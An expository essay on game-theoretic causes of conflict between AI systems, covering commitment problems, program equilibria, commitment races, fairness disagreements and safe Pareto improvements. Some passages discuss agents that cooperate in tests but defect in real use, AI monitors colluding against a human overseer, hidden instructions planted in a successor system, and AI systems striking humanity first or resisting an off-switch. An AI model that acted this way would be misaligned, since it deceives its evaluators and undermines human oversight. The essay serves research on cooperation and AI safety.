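Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak and rising states have also gone to war, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War, although the theory predicts that the declining side will attack because the rising side gains by waiting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that a theory of why wars begin should also explain why they end, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that no version of the commitment problem that existed at the time did this. In the example, war solves A's problem only because the winner takes everything for good, whereas a ceasefire would let B keep growing.

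### First strikes and sources of power

A similar problem arises when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and war costs A 10 and B 15. A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first, 0.3 if B does, and 0.55 if both strike at once. They have agreed that A gets 60 and B gets 40.

| | B keeps the agreement | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 60, 40 | 20, 55 |
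| A strikes | 70, 5 | 45, 30 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 45 and 30. Changing the split would not help, because A needs at least 70 to give up a first strike and B needs at least 55. Together that is 125, which is more than there is to divide.

Powell stresses that the bargaining range still exists, because both sides would prefer a 60 to 40 split to the war they fight, but they have no way to bind themselves to that split. He regards this as a large and rapid shift in power, because if A waits and B strikes, A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3. In this example, that drop is worth 50, twice the total cost of fighting, so war is unavoidable. If A's chance were 0.6 when striking first and 0.4 when struck first, A would need at least 50 and B at least 45, so a split of 52 to 48 would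 hold.

A concession can also cause a shift in power. Some territory makes whoever holds it more likely to win the next conflict, so a state that gives up some of it can expect further demands that will be harder to refuse. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. In earlier models, power changed for outside reasons such as economic growth. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in the same way when the concessions themselves change the balance of power, provided the shift is large and fast enough.

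### Prizes that cannot be divided

A holy site may be worth 100 to whoever controls it and nothing to anyone else. Given the odds and costs in the first example, a war for it is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Both would prefer Powell's lottery, which awards the site to A with probability 0.6.

However, the loser of the draw gets nothing and can still fight. A expects 50 from war and B expects 25, so whichever loses will attack. The draw only postpones the war unless something binds the loser to accept the result. The loser would accept it without being bound if war cost A at least 60 and B at least 40, because neither would then gain anything by fighting.

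Powell concludes that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. Clifton and colleagues seem inconsistent on this point. In the appendix to their post, they list indivisibility, combined with an inability to randomise, among the causes of inefficient conflict, but in a footnote they claim that when rational agents fight over an indivisible prize, the conflict is not inefficient for those agents.

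Both statements can be right, depending on whether the lottery counts as an available outcome. Without it, the only alternatives to war are to give the site to A or to give it to B. Handing it to A leaves B with zero instead of 25, and handing it to B leaves A with zero instead of 50. Neither is better for both sides than the gamble of war, so war is efficient, as the footnote claims. If the lottery counts, both sides prefer it to war, and war is inefficient, as the appendix implies. (Judged after the event, a war over the site is wasteful either way, but the loser had no reason to give it up beforehand.)

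For AI systems, it seems more natural to count a lottery as a possible settlement. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s how two parties who distrust each other can toss a fair coin at a distance. Such parties can easily draw lots, but it is hard to make the loser accept the result.

### Promises written in readable code

People usually rely on courts to enforce their promises. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs able to read each other can do without one. In his setting, each player submits a program that will play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit this program:

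1. Read the other program's source code.
2. Compare it, character by character, with this program's own source code.
3. If the two are identical, cooperate.
4. If they differ anywhere, defect.

If both players submit this program, the comparison succeeds, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. Suppose A instead submits a program that always defects. B's program finds that the code is different, reaches the fourth line and defects too, so A gets 0. No other program would do better for A, because any change in the code makes B's program defect. The same is true for B, so neither player has a reason to deviate.

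In the ordinary game, A can defect while B keeps cooperating, but here A cannot change what its program does without also changing what B's program reads. This works only if the players cannot replace their programs after the programs have read each other, and if the programs they show are the ones that act. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if B submits a program that always defects, A can do no better than submit one too.

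The comparison in the second line is fragile, because an extra space, a renamed variable or a different programming language is enough to make two equally cooperative programs defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that search for a proof of how the other program will behave, however its code is written. One of these, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

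Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to depend on the other first finding a proof about it. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof of P, so the code makes it possible to prove that *if* P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a proof of this conditional statement guarantees a proof of P. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length to show that both copies find the proof and cooperate.

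Similar reasoning shows that two copies of CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other when *k* is large, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues show that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets −1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, it also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it.

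The limit on proof length also affects whether a program cooperates. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD with a limit of ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. A program can instead simulate the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that simulate each other may never finish, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that each should cooperate with some small probability without running the simulation, which eventually ends the chain.

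In 2010, Adam Kalai and three co-authors proved that when no information is hidden, two players with binding devices like those described earlier can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. The construction resembles Tennenholtz's program but replaces defection with the harshest available punishment.

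In the example of shifting power, A can secure 150 and B can secure 25 by fighting today. Every division of the 200 that gives A between 150 and 175 is therefore possible in equilibrium, including an 80-20 split on both days. A's device refrains from attacking, and B's device hands over 80 tomorrow, when B could otherwise refuse. Devices can also solve the holy site problem. If each player puts a random number into its device, the devices can combine the two numbers into a draw that neither side controls, and the loser's device then gives up the site.

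As with disclosure devices, the players may still fight if their devices are set to different divisions, unless the devices can also renegotiate.

### When agents can see only part of each other

In practice, an agent can rarely read another agent's complete code, and even when it can, it may not be able to predict what the code will do. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. An agent might get these probabilities from testing its opponent, or from knowing only which company built the opponent.

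Letting players read each other's programs provably adds nothing if each player can change how its program behaves without changing what the other side observes. Pure equilibria can then support only the outcomes they support in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both players defect. For example, an agent that can distinguish tests from real encounters can cooperate in every test and defect in the real encounters. Tests therefore help to enforce a promise only if the agent cannot tell them apart from the situations in which it must keep that promise.

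To measure how much information is enough, Duclaux and colleagues studied eight short programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They varied *transparency* from 0 to 1, where transparency is the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the available information removes. They also varied the programs' *caution*. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.8 to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. For each combination of transparency and caution, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common.

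Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and information based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

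These figures come from one game and eight simple programs, so little can be inferred from them about how much one AI system would need to know about another. Two of the matchups also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer to that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The more robust finding is that partial information about an agent can support cooperation, provided that it would reveal a change in the agent's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues also regard this as a danger, because transparency may help two AI systems to collude when they are supposed to check each other's work for a human overseer.

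Language models offer another way to read an opponent's program. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that a neural network can make little use of another's parameters. They therefore have agents write their strategies as source code, which a language model can read. The model writes a program in response to its opponent's, then revises it using the scores from play and tests of whether the code runs. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first proposing the central idea in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, which evaluated how language models play games in which they can read each other's code.

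A language model can recognise that two differently worded programs do the same thing, so it avoids the fragility of Tennenholtz's comparison. But it can misread a program, whereas DUPOC cooperates only when it has a proof. The experiments by Lin and colleagues are not a strong test of commitment, because agents in coordination and foraging tasks have much less to gain by betraying each other than players in a Prisoner's Dilemma do.

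### A joint successor

Two AI systems might also hand control to a third. Clifton and colleagues describe a "value handshake", in which the parties build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example of shifting power, A and B could transfer everything they control to a system designed to divide each day's 100 into shares of 80 and 20. B could not then demand more tomorrow, because the successor would control the resources that would have made B stronger.

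Each party must first be convinced that the successor will carry out the treaty. If B did most of the work of building it, A would have to rule out a hidden instruction to favour B once the transfer was complete. The result on undetectable changes in behaviour also applies here, so a successor that passes every test A can devise may still act differently in situations A did not test. Clifton and colleagues warned that early AI systems may not be capable of such checks.

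The parties also have to enforce the transfer itself. If A gives up its weapons first, B can keep its own and attack. They could transfer their resources in small steps so that neither gets far ahead, but this takes time, and the balance of power may shift before they finish.

Clifton and colleagues are also unsure whether a modest improvement in the ability to make promises would reduce conflict. The same ability makes threats more credible, so agents might make more threats and have to carry out some of them. Partial progress towards perfect commitment and disclosure could make conflict worse, even if fully achieving both would remove the problems described so far. Clifton and colleagues report that some of their organisation's unpublished modelling supports this concern.

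### Fast growth in AI capabilities

The example of shifting power applies to AI because AI's capabilities may grow faster than those of any state. Goldstein uses it to analyze conflict between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. Humanity is in A's position, because it may be stronger today but expects to fall behind, and the AI systems are in B's. Humanity may attack while it still can, or the AI systems may expect this and strike first.

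Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift. Language models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly instead of building up. And AI systems may help to design better AI systems, which would speed up progress. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, citing a 1996 paper in which Fearon argued that rational parties may be able to keep avoiding war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. As the example with four instalments shows, B can then pay A along the way.

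The evidence for such jumps is less clear than Goldstein suggests. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of them result from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under finer measures. The model also depends on the chance of winning a war, and Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to convert a multiple-choice test score into that chance. Steady improvement in test scores could still produce a sudden military advantage, or very little advantage.

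Some bargains that humans and AI systems might want to make would themselves shift power. AI systems would become stronger if humans allowed them to improve themselves, and weaker if they accepted an off-switch. Goldstein argues that compromise on these issues is unusually difficult, because even a limited right to self-improvement causes a limited shift in power. But a limited shift need not cause war if it is small enough for the rising side to compensate the other. This supports his proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities, though a cap would also need enforcement that still worked after the systems had become stronger.

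Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a conflict between states in which AI is a source of power rather than a party. In their scenario, the United States may develop AI systems far more capable than anyone else's, and rival states fear that it would use these systems to threaten their survival. The rivals are in A's position and might attack to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure them by showing that it would not use such an advantage against them.

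A state's promise not to use AI to dominate others can be hard to trust for two reasons. First, AI may shift the balance of power. A state's behaviour while others can resist it is weak evidence of what it will do when they no longer can, and a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Second, intentions change. Governments are replaced, and leaders who sincerely want restraint may think differently once domination is within reach, so even proof of a government's present intentions may be weak evidence of its later ones.

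A government that breaks a public promise may lose its reputation and the support of its voters, which can make the promise credible. But the promise will reassure a rival only if the expected loss exceeds what even an aggressive government would hope to gain from its advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other states might not be able to punish a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful.

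Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to use its advantage in this way. These guarantees do not depend on anyone's later intentions, but the more effective mechanisms they discuss are speculative and partly rely on technology that does not yet exist. They conclude that the United States would find it difficult to make its restraint credible if it were certain to gain the advantage.

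It becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to obtain it, or whether it would use it against them. In the earlier example, suppose A is also unsure whether B will grow stronger. If B does not, A would still win tomorrow with probability 0.8 and could get up to 95 of tomorrow's prize. Peace is then worth up to 195 − 70*q* to A, where *q* is the probability that B does grow stronger. This is at least as good as the 150 from war as long as *q* is no more than about 0.64. Patell and Guest similarly argue that restraint need not convince rivals completely if it makes them confident enough not to attack.

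Neither of these analyses models two AI systems in conflict. Such systems might be able to show each other their code, whereas a government cannot show what its future leaders will intend. But a system's current code is only weak evidence of how it will act after its developers retrain it or it rewrites itself. To credibly promise how it will act after a shift in power, a system would also have to show that it will still keep the promise after those changes.

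## Conflict caused by incompatible demands

Two parties can end up fighting even if they have no secrets from each other and can make any promise binding. In the first example, any division that gives A between 50 and 75 is better for both than war. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 70 and B simultaneously binds itself to accept no less than 40. Either demand could be part of a peaceful settlement, but together they come to 110, which is more than there is to divide, so the two sides fight.

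Clifton calls conflict caused by incompatible demands miscoordination. A bargaining range usually contains many efficient settlements, each side prefers a different one, and being rational doesn't determine which one to choose. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been certain of avoiding war in the Cuban missile crisis, because this problem has little to do with bargaining skill.

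### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dispute over when to meet. A and B each have an AI assistant that names one of three slots, and the meeting happens only if both name the same slot. In each pair of payoffs, A's comes first.

| | B names slot 1 | B names slot 2 | B names slot 3 |
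|---|---|---|---|
| A names slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A names slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A names slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose at first that only slots 1 and 2 are available. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B yielding and naming slot 1. Insisting on slot 1 is worth 3*q* to A. Yielding is worth 1 − *q*, because A gets 1 from slot 2 if B insists on it. Insisting is better whenever *q* is above 1/4, and the same is true for B. If each thinks the other will yield with probability 1/2, insisting is worth 1.5 and yielding 0.5, so both insist and get nothing.

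This is a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, those beliefs may be wrong. The game has one Nash equilibrium in which both players name slot 1 and another in which both name slot 2, but the players cannot deduce which one they are in. In a third, each player insists on its preferred slot with probability 3/4. They then name different slots 5/8 of the time and get 0.75 each on average, less than the 1 that either could get by yielding to an opponent who was sure to insist.

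Adding slot 3 does not solve the problem, because it has value only if both players name it. Talking beforehand may not solve it either, because each player has an incentive to convince the other that it will insist, whatever it plans to do.

More intelligence would help if it made the players' beliefs agree, but they may have no shared evidence to reason from. Torges points out that an AI system's expectations about its opponents could depend on the random numbers that set its initial parameters, or on the opponents it happened to meet in training. Two systems could keep different expectations for a long time, because an opponent's past behaviour is usually consistent with several theories of what it will do next.

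### Why reading each other's code is not enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that can read each other's code can cooperate. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the same ability may not help in the Scheduling Game. Suppose players A and B each submit one of two programs. A's *firm* program always names slot 1. A's *flexible* program names slot 2 if B's code is "always slot 2", and otherwise names slot 1. B's two programs are the same, but with the slots swapped.

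| | B submits firm | B submits flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A submits firm | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A submits flexible | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs are the same as in the game with two slots, with "firm" replacing insisting and "flexible" replacing yielding. A should therefore submit the firm program if it thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that B will submit the flexible one. A might well think so, because the flexible program takes advantage of opponents that yield and avoids a clash with those that never do. If B reasons the same way, both submit firm programs and get nothing.

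Each program can read the other perfectly, but the firm program names the same slot whatever it reads. The players needed to know each other's programs earlier, when they were choosing which to submit. This matters less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation stands out as the outcome to aim for. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni warns against assuming that agents who can solve such problems can also solve bargaining problems, where they may insist on different efficient outcomes.

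### The race to commit first

A player that commits first, and lets the other see it, no longer has to guess what the other will choose. If A irrevocably submits "always slot 1" before B has chosen, B gets 1 if it names slot 1 and nothing if it names any other, so B names slot 1 and A gets 3. But B could have done the same to A, so each has a reason to commit before the other does.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes commitment races as a danger for agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and disregard how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself, however unjust. Kokotajlo compares the race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel,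 but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

An agent can move first without acting earlier in time. If its opponent works out what it has committed to and adapts, the opponent has in effect moved second, even if the two have never met. Learning about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought much about whom they will face.

A version of the Scheduling Game shows how strong the pressure to commit early can be. Suppose that A and B, given time to think, would both decide to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each on average. Let *w* be the probability that B waits to think. Committing at once is worth 3*w* to A. Waiting is worth 2*w* + (1 − *w*), because A gets only 1 if B has meanwhile committed to slot 2. Committing at once is therefore better if *w* is above 1/2. If each player thinks the other will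 probably wait, both commit at once and get nothing.

Even agents that check for earlier commitments can clash if checking takes time. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that the other has too.

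Kokotajlo considers the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so AI systems might not either. He replies that people can seldom make lifelong commitments at will, but an AI system might do so by altering its own code, and might more easily convince others that the commitment is real. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people. He presents these as reasons for concern but is not certain that the problem is a big one.

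### Waiting, conditions and prediction

Agents could agree to wait, for instance by making every commitment revocable for a fixed period. But they would first have to agree on the rule, and they could still race to commit at the moment when commitments become final.

An agent could also refuse to find out what its opponent has committed to. A blindfolded driver cannot see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so throwing it out gains the other driver nothing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first defended a version of this idea for artificial superintelligence (ASI), in which an agent avoids simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. Refusing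 to look protects an agent from pressure, but two agents that both commit without looking can still make incompatible demands.

A more promising approach is to make demands conditional. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of commitments, in which agents whose first demands are incompatible move to a second bargaining process, and then to a third if that fails too. This would prevent the crudest failures, in which an agent never considered that its opponent might also have made a commitment. It does not remove the incentive to be inflexible because, as DiGiovanni argues, each agent still gains by limiting how much its decisions depend on the other's. Torges adds that the choice of a second process usually favours one side, so the agents may disagree about that as well, leading to what he calls "incompatibility problems all the way down". Renegotiation partly answers the separate question of whether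 agents would at least accept a fallback that leaves neither of them worse off.

Capable agents might also foresee the race and refuse to reward anyone who wins it. If A can predict that B will reject any demand designed to exploit B, A has nothing to gain by committing early. This works only if A takes B's policy into account. If A expects most opponents to give way, it may deliberately ignore B's policy, for the same reason that B ignores A's demand. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to arrive at decision procedures similar enough to rule this out, although he expects that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict.

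### Different ideas of fairness

Agents often have principles for choosing among settlements, and these can prevent a clash if both sides use the same ones. Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

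The two definitions can lead to very different divisions. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives 50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B uses the Nash solution, their claims total about 117, and each regards the other as the aggressor.

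Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this *normative disagreement*. Their simplest example is a choice between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Going to Bach together is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, going to Stravinsky together is worth 2 to each, and going to different concerts is worth nothing. Bach gives the highest total, 5. Stravinsky gives the most to whoever gets least. A fair coin toss gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. An impartial principle therefore supports each of the three options. If Bach were worth 3 to A and 2 to B, and Stravinsky 2 to A and 3 to B, every impartial principle would recommend the coin toss.

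Stastny and colleagues tested how learning agents handle such cases by training pairs of agents in four games and then matching agents from different pairs. Two of the games, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, had a single obvious form of cooperation, and agents from different pairs usually cooperated. In the other two, a repeated version of the concert game and a game of collecting coins on a grid, the most productive form of cooperation favoured one agent. In these games, agents trained separately on the same principle did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair, and agents trained on different principles did much worse.

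Some of the failures did not require anyone to choose a principle of fairness. One training method, in which each agent allows for how its actions will affect the other's learning, has no explicit standard of fairness, yet separate runs of it on the concert game settled on different concerts. In the coin game, agents using another method sometimes mistook an opponent's attempt to even out the payoffs for cheating and punished it.

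Torges finds a human parallel in experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 percent of the sum, whereas averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Most studies that paired people from different cultures found that they cooperated less than people from the same culture. Torges treats this as weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

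Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow more than one principle. In their version, an agent has a list of principles and starts with one. If its opponent seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as cheating. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common.

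However, an agent that will accept either the highest total or the more equal outcome always gets the equal one if its opponent accepts nothing else. In the concert game, a flexible A would get 2 instead of 4. Each agent therefore has a reason to accept only the principle that suits it best, and if both do so, they face the same problem as in the Scheduling Game. The experiments also made the problem easier than it may be in practice, because the agents knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list written by the researchers.

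Torges argues that developers are better placed to settle these questions than the systems they build. Developers do not yet know which bargaining rule would favour them, but they know they want to avoid a disaster, so they have less to argue about. They could agree on compatible training methods or build a single system together. They would still have to divide the benefits, though, and developers in a close race might each commit to a choice before learning what the other chose.

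### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent may be able to cooperate with others whose idea of fairness differs from its own without encouraging them to exploit it. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that an agent accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the bargain the agent considers fair. Suppose A considers 12 each to be fair, B considers 11 for A and 13 for B to be fair, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. If A accepted B's proposal, others would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But A can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for B, because B then gets less than the 12 it would have got under A's idea of fairness. Both still get more than 8.

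In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky later described a version that relies on chance. A proposes how to divide $10, and B either accepts or leaves both with nothing. B thinks $5 each is fair, but A offers B $4 and would keep $6. If B always accepted, A would have a reason to offer less than $5 every time, but if B always refused, a small, honest disagreement would cost them the whole $10. B therefore accepts with a probability of 0.83, slightly below 5/6. On average, A then gets 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, just under the $5 A would get from an equal split, and B gets 0.83 × $4 = $3.32.

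More generally, B accepts an offer of *x* dollars, for *x* below 5, with a probability a little under 5/(10 − *x*). The table shows one set of probabilities that follows this rule, next to the acceptance rates that *Ultimatum Game* reports from an experiment with people.

| Offer to B | B accepts, by the rule | A's average | People accept | A's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1.00 | $5.00 | 0.96 | $4.80 |
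| $4 | 0.83 | $4.98 | 0.79 | $4.74 |
| $3 | 0.70 | $4.90 | 0.45 | $3.15 |
| $2 | 0.60 | $4.80 | 0.27 | $2.16 |
| $1 | 0.53 | $4.77 | 0.20 | $1.80 |

People's refusals also remove the gain from making a low offer, but they destroy more value than the rule requires.

The same reasoning suggests that more destructive conflicts need to happen less often. Suppose a refusal leads to a war that leaves each side with −94 instead of zero. B then needs to refuse the offer of $4 only slightly more than 1% of the time, because at 1% A's expected payoff is 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 94 = 5. But this works only if B knows how much A would lose in a war and A knows that B will follow the rule.

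Some loss is unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no incentive to misrepresent their preferences, and Yudkowsky proposed the rule after that proof. In the example, if A sincerely believes that $6 is its fair share, the two sides lose the $10 with probability 0.17.

The rule also has to be stricter if other agents are more lenient. Suppose B accepts $3 with probability 0.7, so offering it earns A $4.90 on average, but some agents accept it with probability 0.9, which earns A $6.30. If A cannot tell them apart and more than 1 in 14 agents are lenient, A does better by offering everyone $3. B would have to refuse more often to prevent this, and more deals would fail.

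The problem is harder if A will not adapt. Yudkowsky recommends the same firmness to the proposer. If B's code rejects anything below $9, A should offer $9 at most 55 percent of the time, so that nobody gains by rewriting themselves to be as stubborn as B. This policy deters only agents that expect to face it, so an agent that expects others to give in may still commit to demanding $9. *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice. DiGiovanni considers existing proposals for handling incompatible demands promising but notes that they face problems with incentives and credibility.

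### Two rarer causes

Agents can also fail to reach the best outcome when they agree about which one it is. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, while a hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and nothing otherwise. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, because a hunter should choose stag only if the other is more than 3/4 likely to do the same. The earlier example of limited and total war has this structure.

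Agents that can make conditional promises can easily avoid the worse equilibrium. A hunter who commits to hunting stag if the other makes the same commitment, and to hunting hare otherwise, is sure of a payoff of at least 3. The same kind of promise does not solve the Scheduling Game, because the players disagree about which slot to promise.

The other cause is fear that someone will punish cooperation. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, B can also punish A by reducing A's payoff to −10. A can submit a program that cooperates with cooperative programs, or one that always defects. A thinks B's program is probably cooperative, but that with probability *s* it punishes conditional cooperators and merely defects against programs that always defect. Submitting the cooperative program is then worth 2(1 − *s*) −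 10*s* to A, and always defecting is worth 0. A will defect if *s* is above 1/6, even if B's program is in fact cooperative. Clifton finds this situation implausible, since few agents would have a reason to punish cooperation and spare defection, but an agent that holds such a belief can rationally defect.

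## Renegotiation as a limit on the losses from failed bargaining

Agents that cannot agree on a settlement may still be able to agree to make the failure less destructive. They can keep their demands and change only what happens when those demands are incompatible.

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to all players' strategies that leaves nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposed such changes for people who delegate a decision and cannot predict what their delegates will do. To judge an ordinary compromise, each side must estimate what it would get without one, and if both expect to win, no compromise looks good to both. Neither side needs this estimate to accept a safe Pareto improvement, because each does at least as well with it, whatever would have happened otherwise.

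### Changing the delegates' instructions

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, A and B, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army.

| | B demands, armed | B yields, armed | B demands, unarmed | B yields, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demands, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
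| A yields, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| A demands, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| A yields, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each commission does better with an army whatever the other does. Both therefore arm, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a war that gives each a payoff of −3.

The two governments can prevent this by each telling its commission to raise no army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions now face the same four pairs of payoffs as they did when both were armed, so they have no reason to choose differently. If they would have clashed before, they still clash, but the clash is now between unarmed leaders and is actually worth 1 to each country. Every other result is worth what it was before.

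The governments do not need to know how likely war was. In one equilibrium of the original game, each commission makes an armed demand with probability 1/4, so war occurs one time in sixteen. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would never have clashed, the instructions do not lower either country's payoff.

Each instruction must depend on the other government giving the matching one, because otherwise a country could arm and invade its unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that can read each other can support any safe improvement in a Nash equilibrium, provided the original game already gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff.

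The argument assumes that delegates ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt. A commission might be bolder when no soldiers are at risk, even if it is instructed to treat a clash as equally bad. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the description of a game should include any context that matters. This keeps the mathematics valid, but it means two games count as the same only if no difference between their settings affects the delegates.

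### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* applies this idea to threats. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict credits it to Tobias Baumann's work from 2017 and 2018.

Suppose B threatens to wreck A's factory unless A pays 30. Carrying out the threat would cost A 80 and B 5. A has an AI system negotiate for it, and gives the system an extra goal of preventing anyone from deleting a certain worthless file. The system treats losing the file as equally bad as losing the factory, so it is equally likely to pay to save either. If deleting the file would cost B only 4, B does better by threatening the file. B still gets 30 if the system pays, but if the system refuses, B deletes the file at a cost of 4 rather than 5, and A keeps its factory.

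The system must be as likely to give in to the new threat as to an equally credible threat of the old kind, a requirement that the Center on Long-Term Risk calls *concession equivalence*. If the system gave in less often, B would go back to threatening the factory. If it gave in more often, A would lose more to extortion. The new threat should also be slightly easier for B to carry out, to make up for the risk that the system does not care about the file. A system can follow this policy in negotiations without changing its values more generally.

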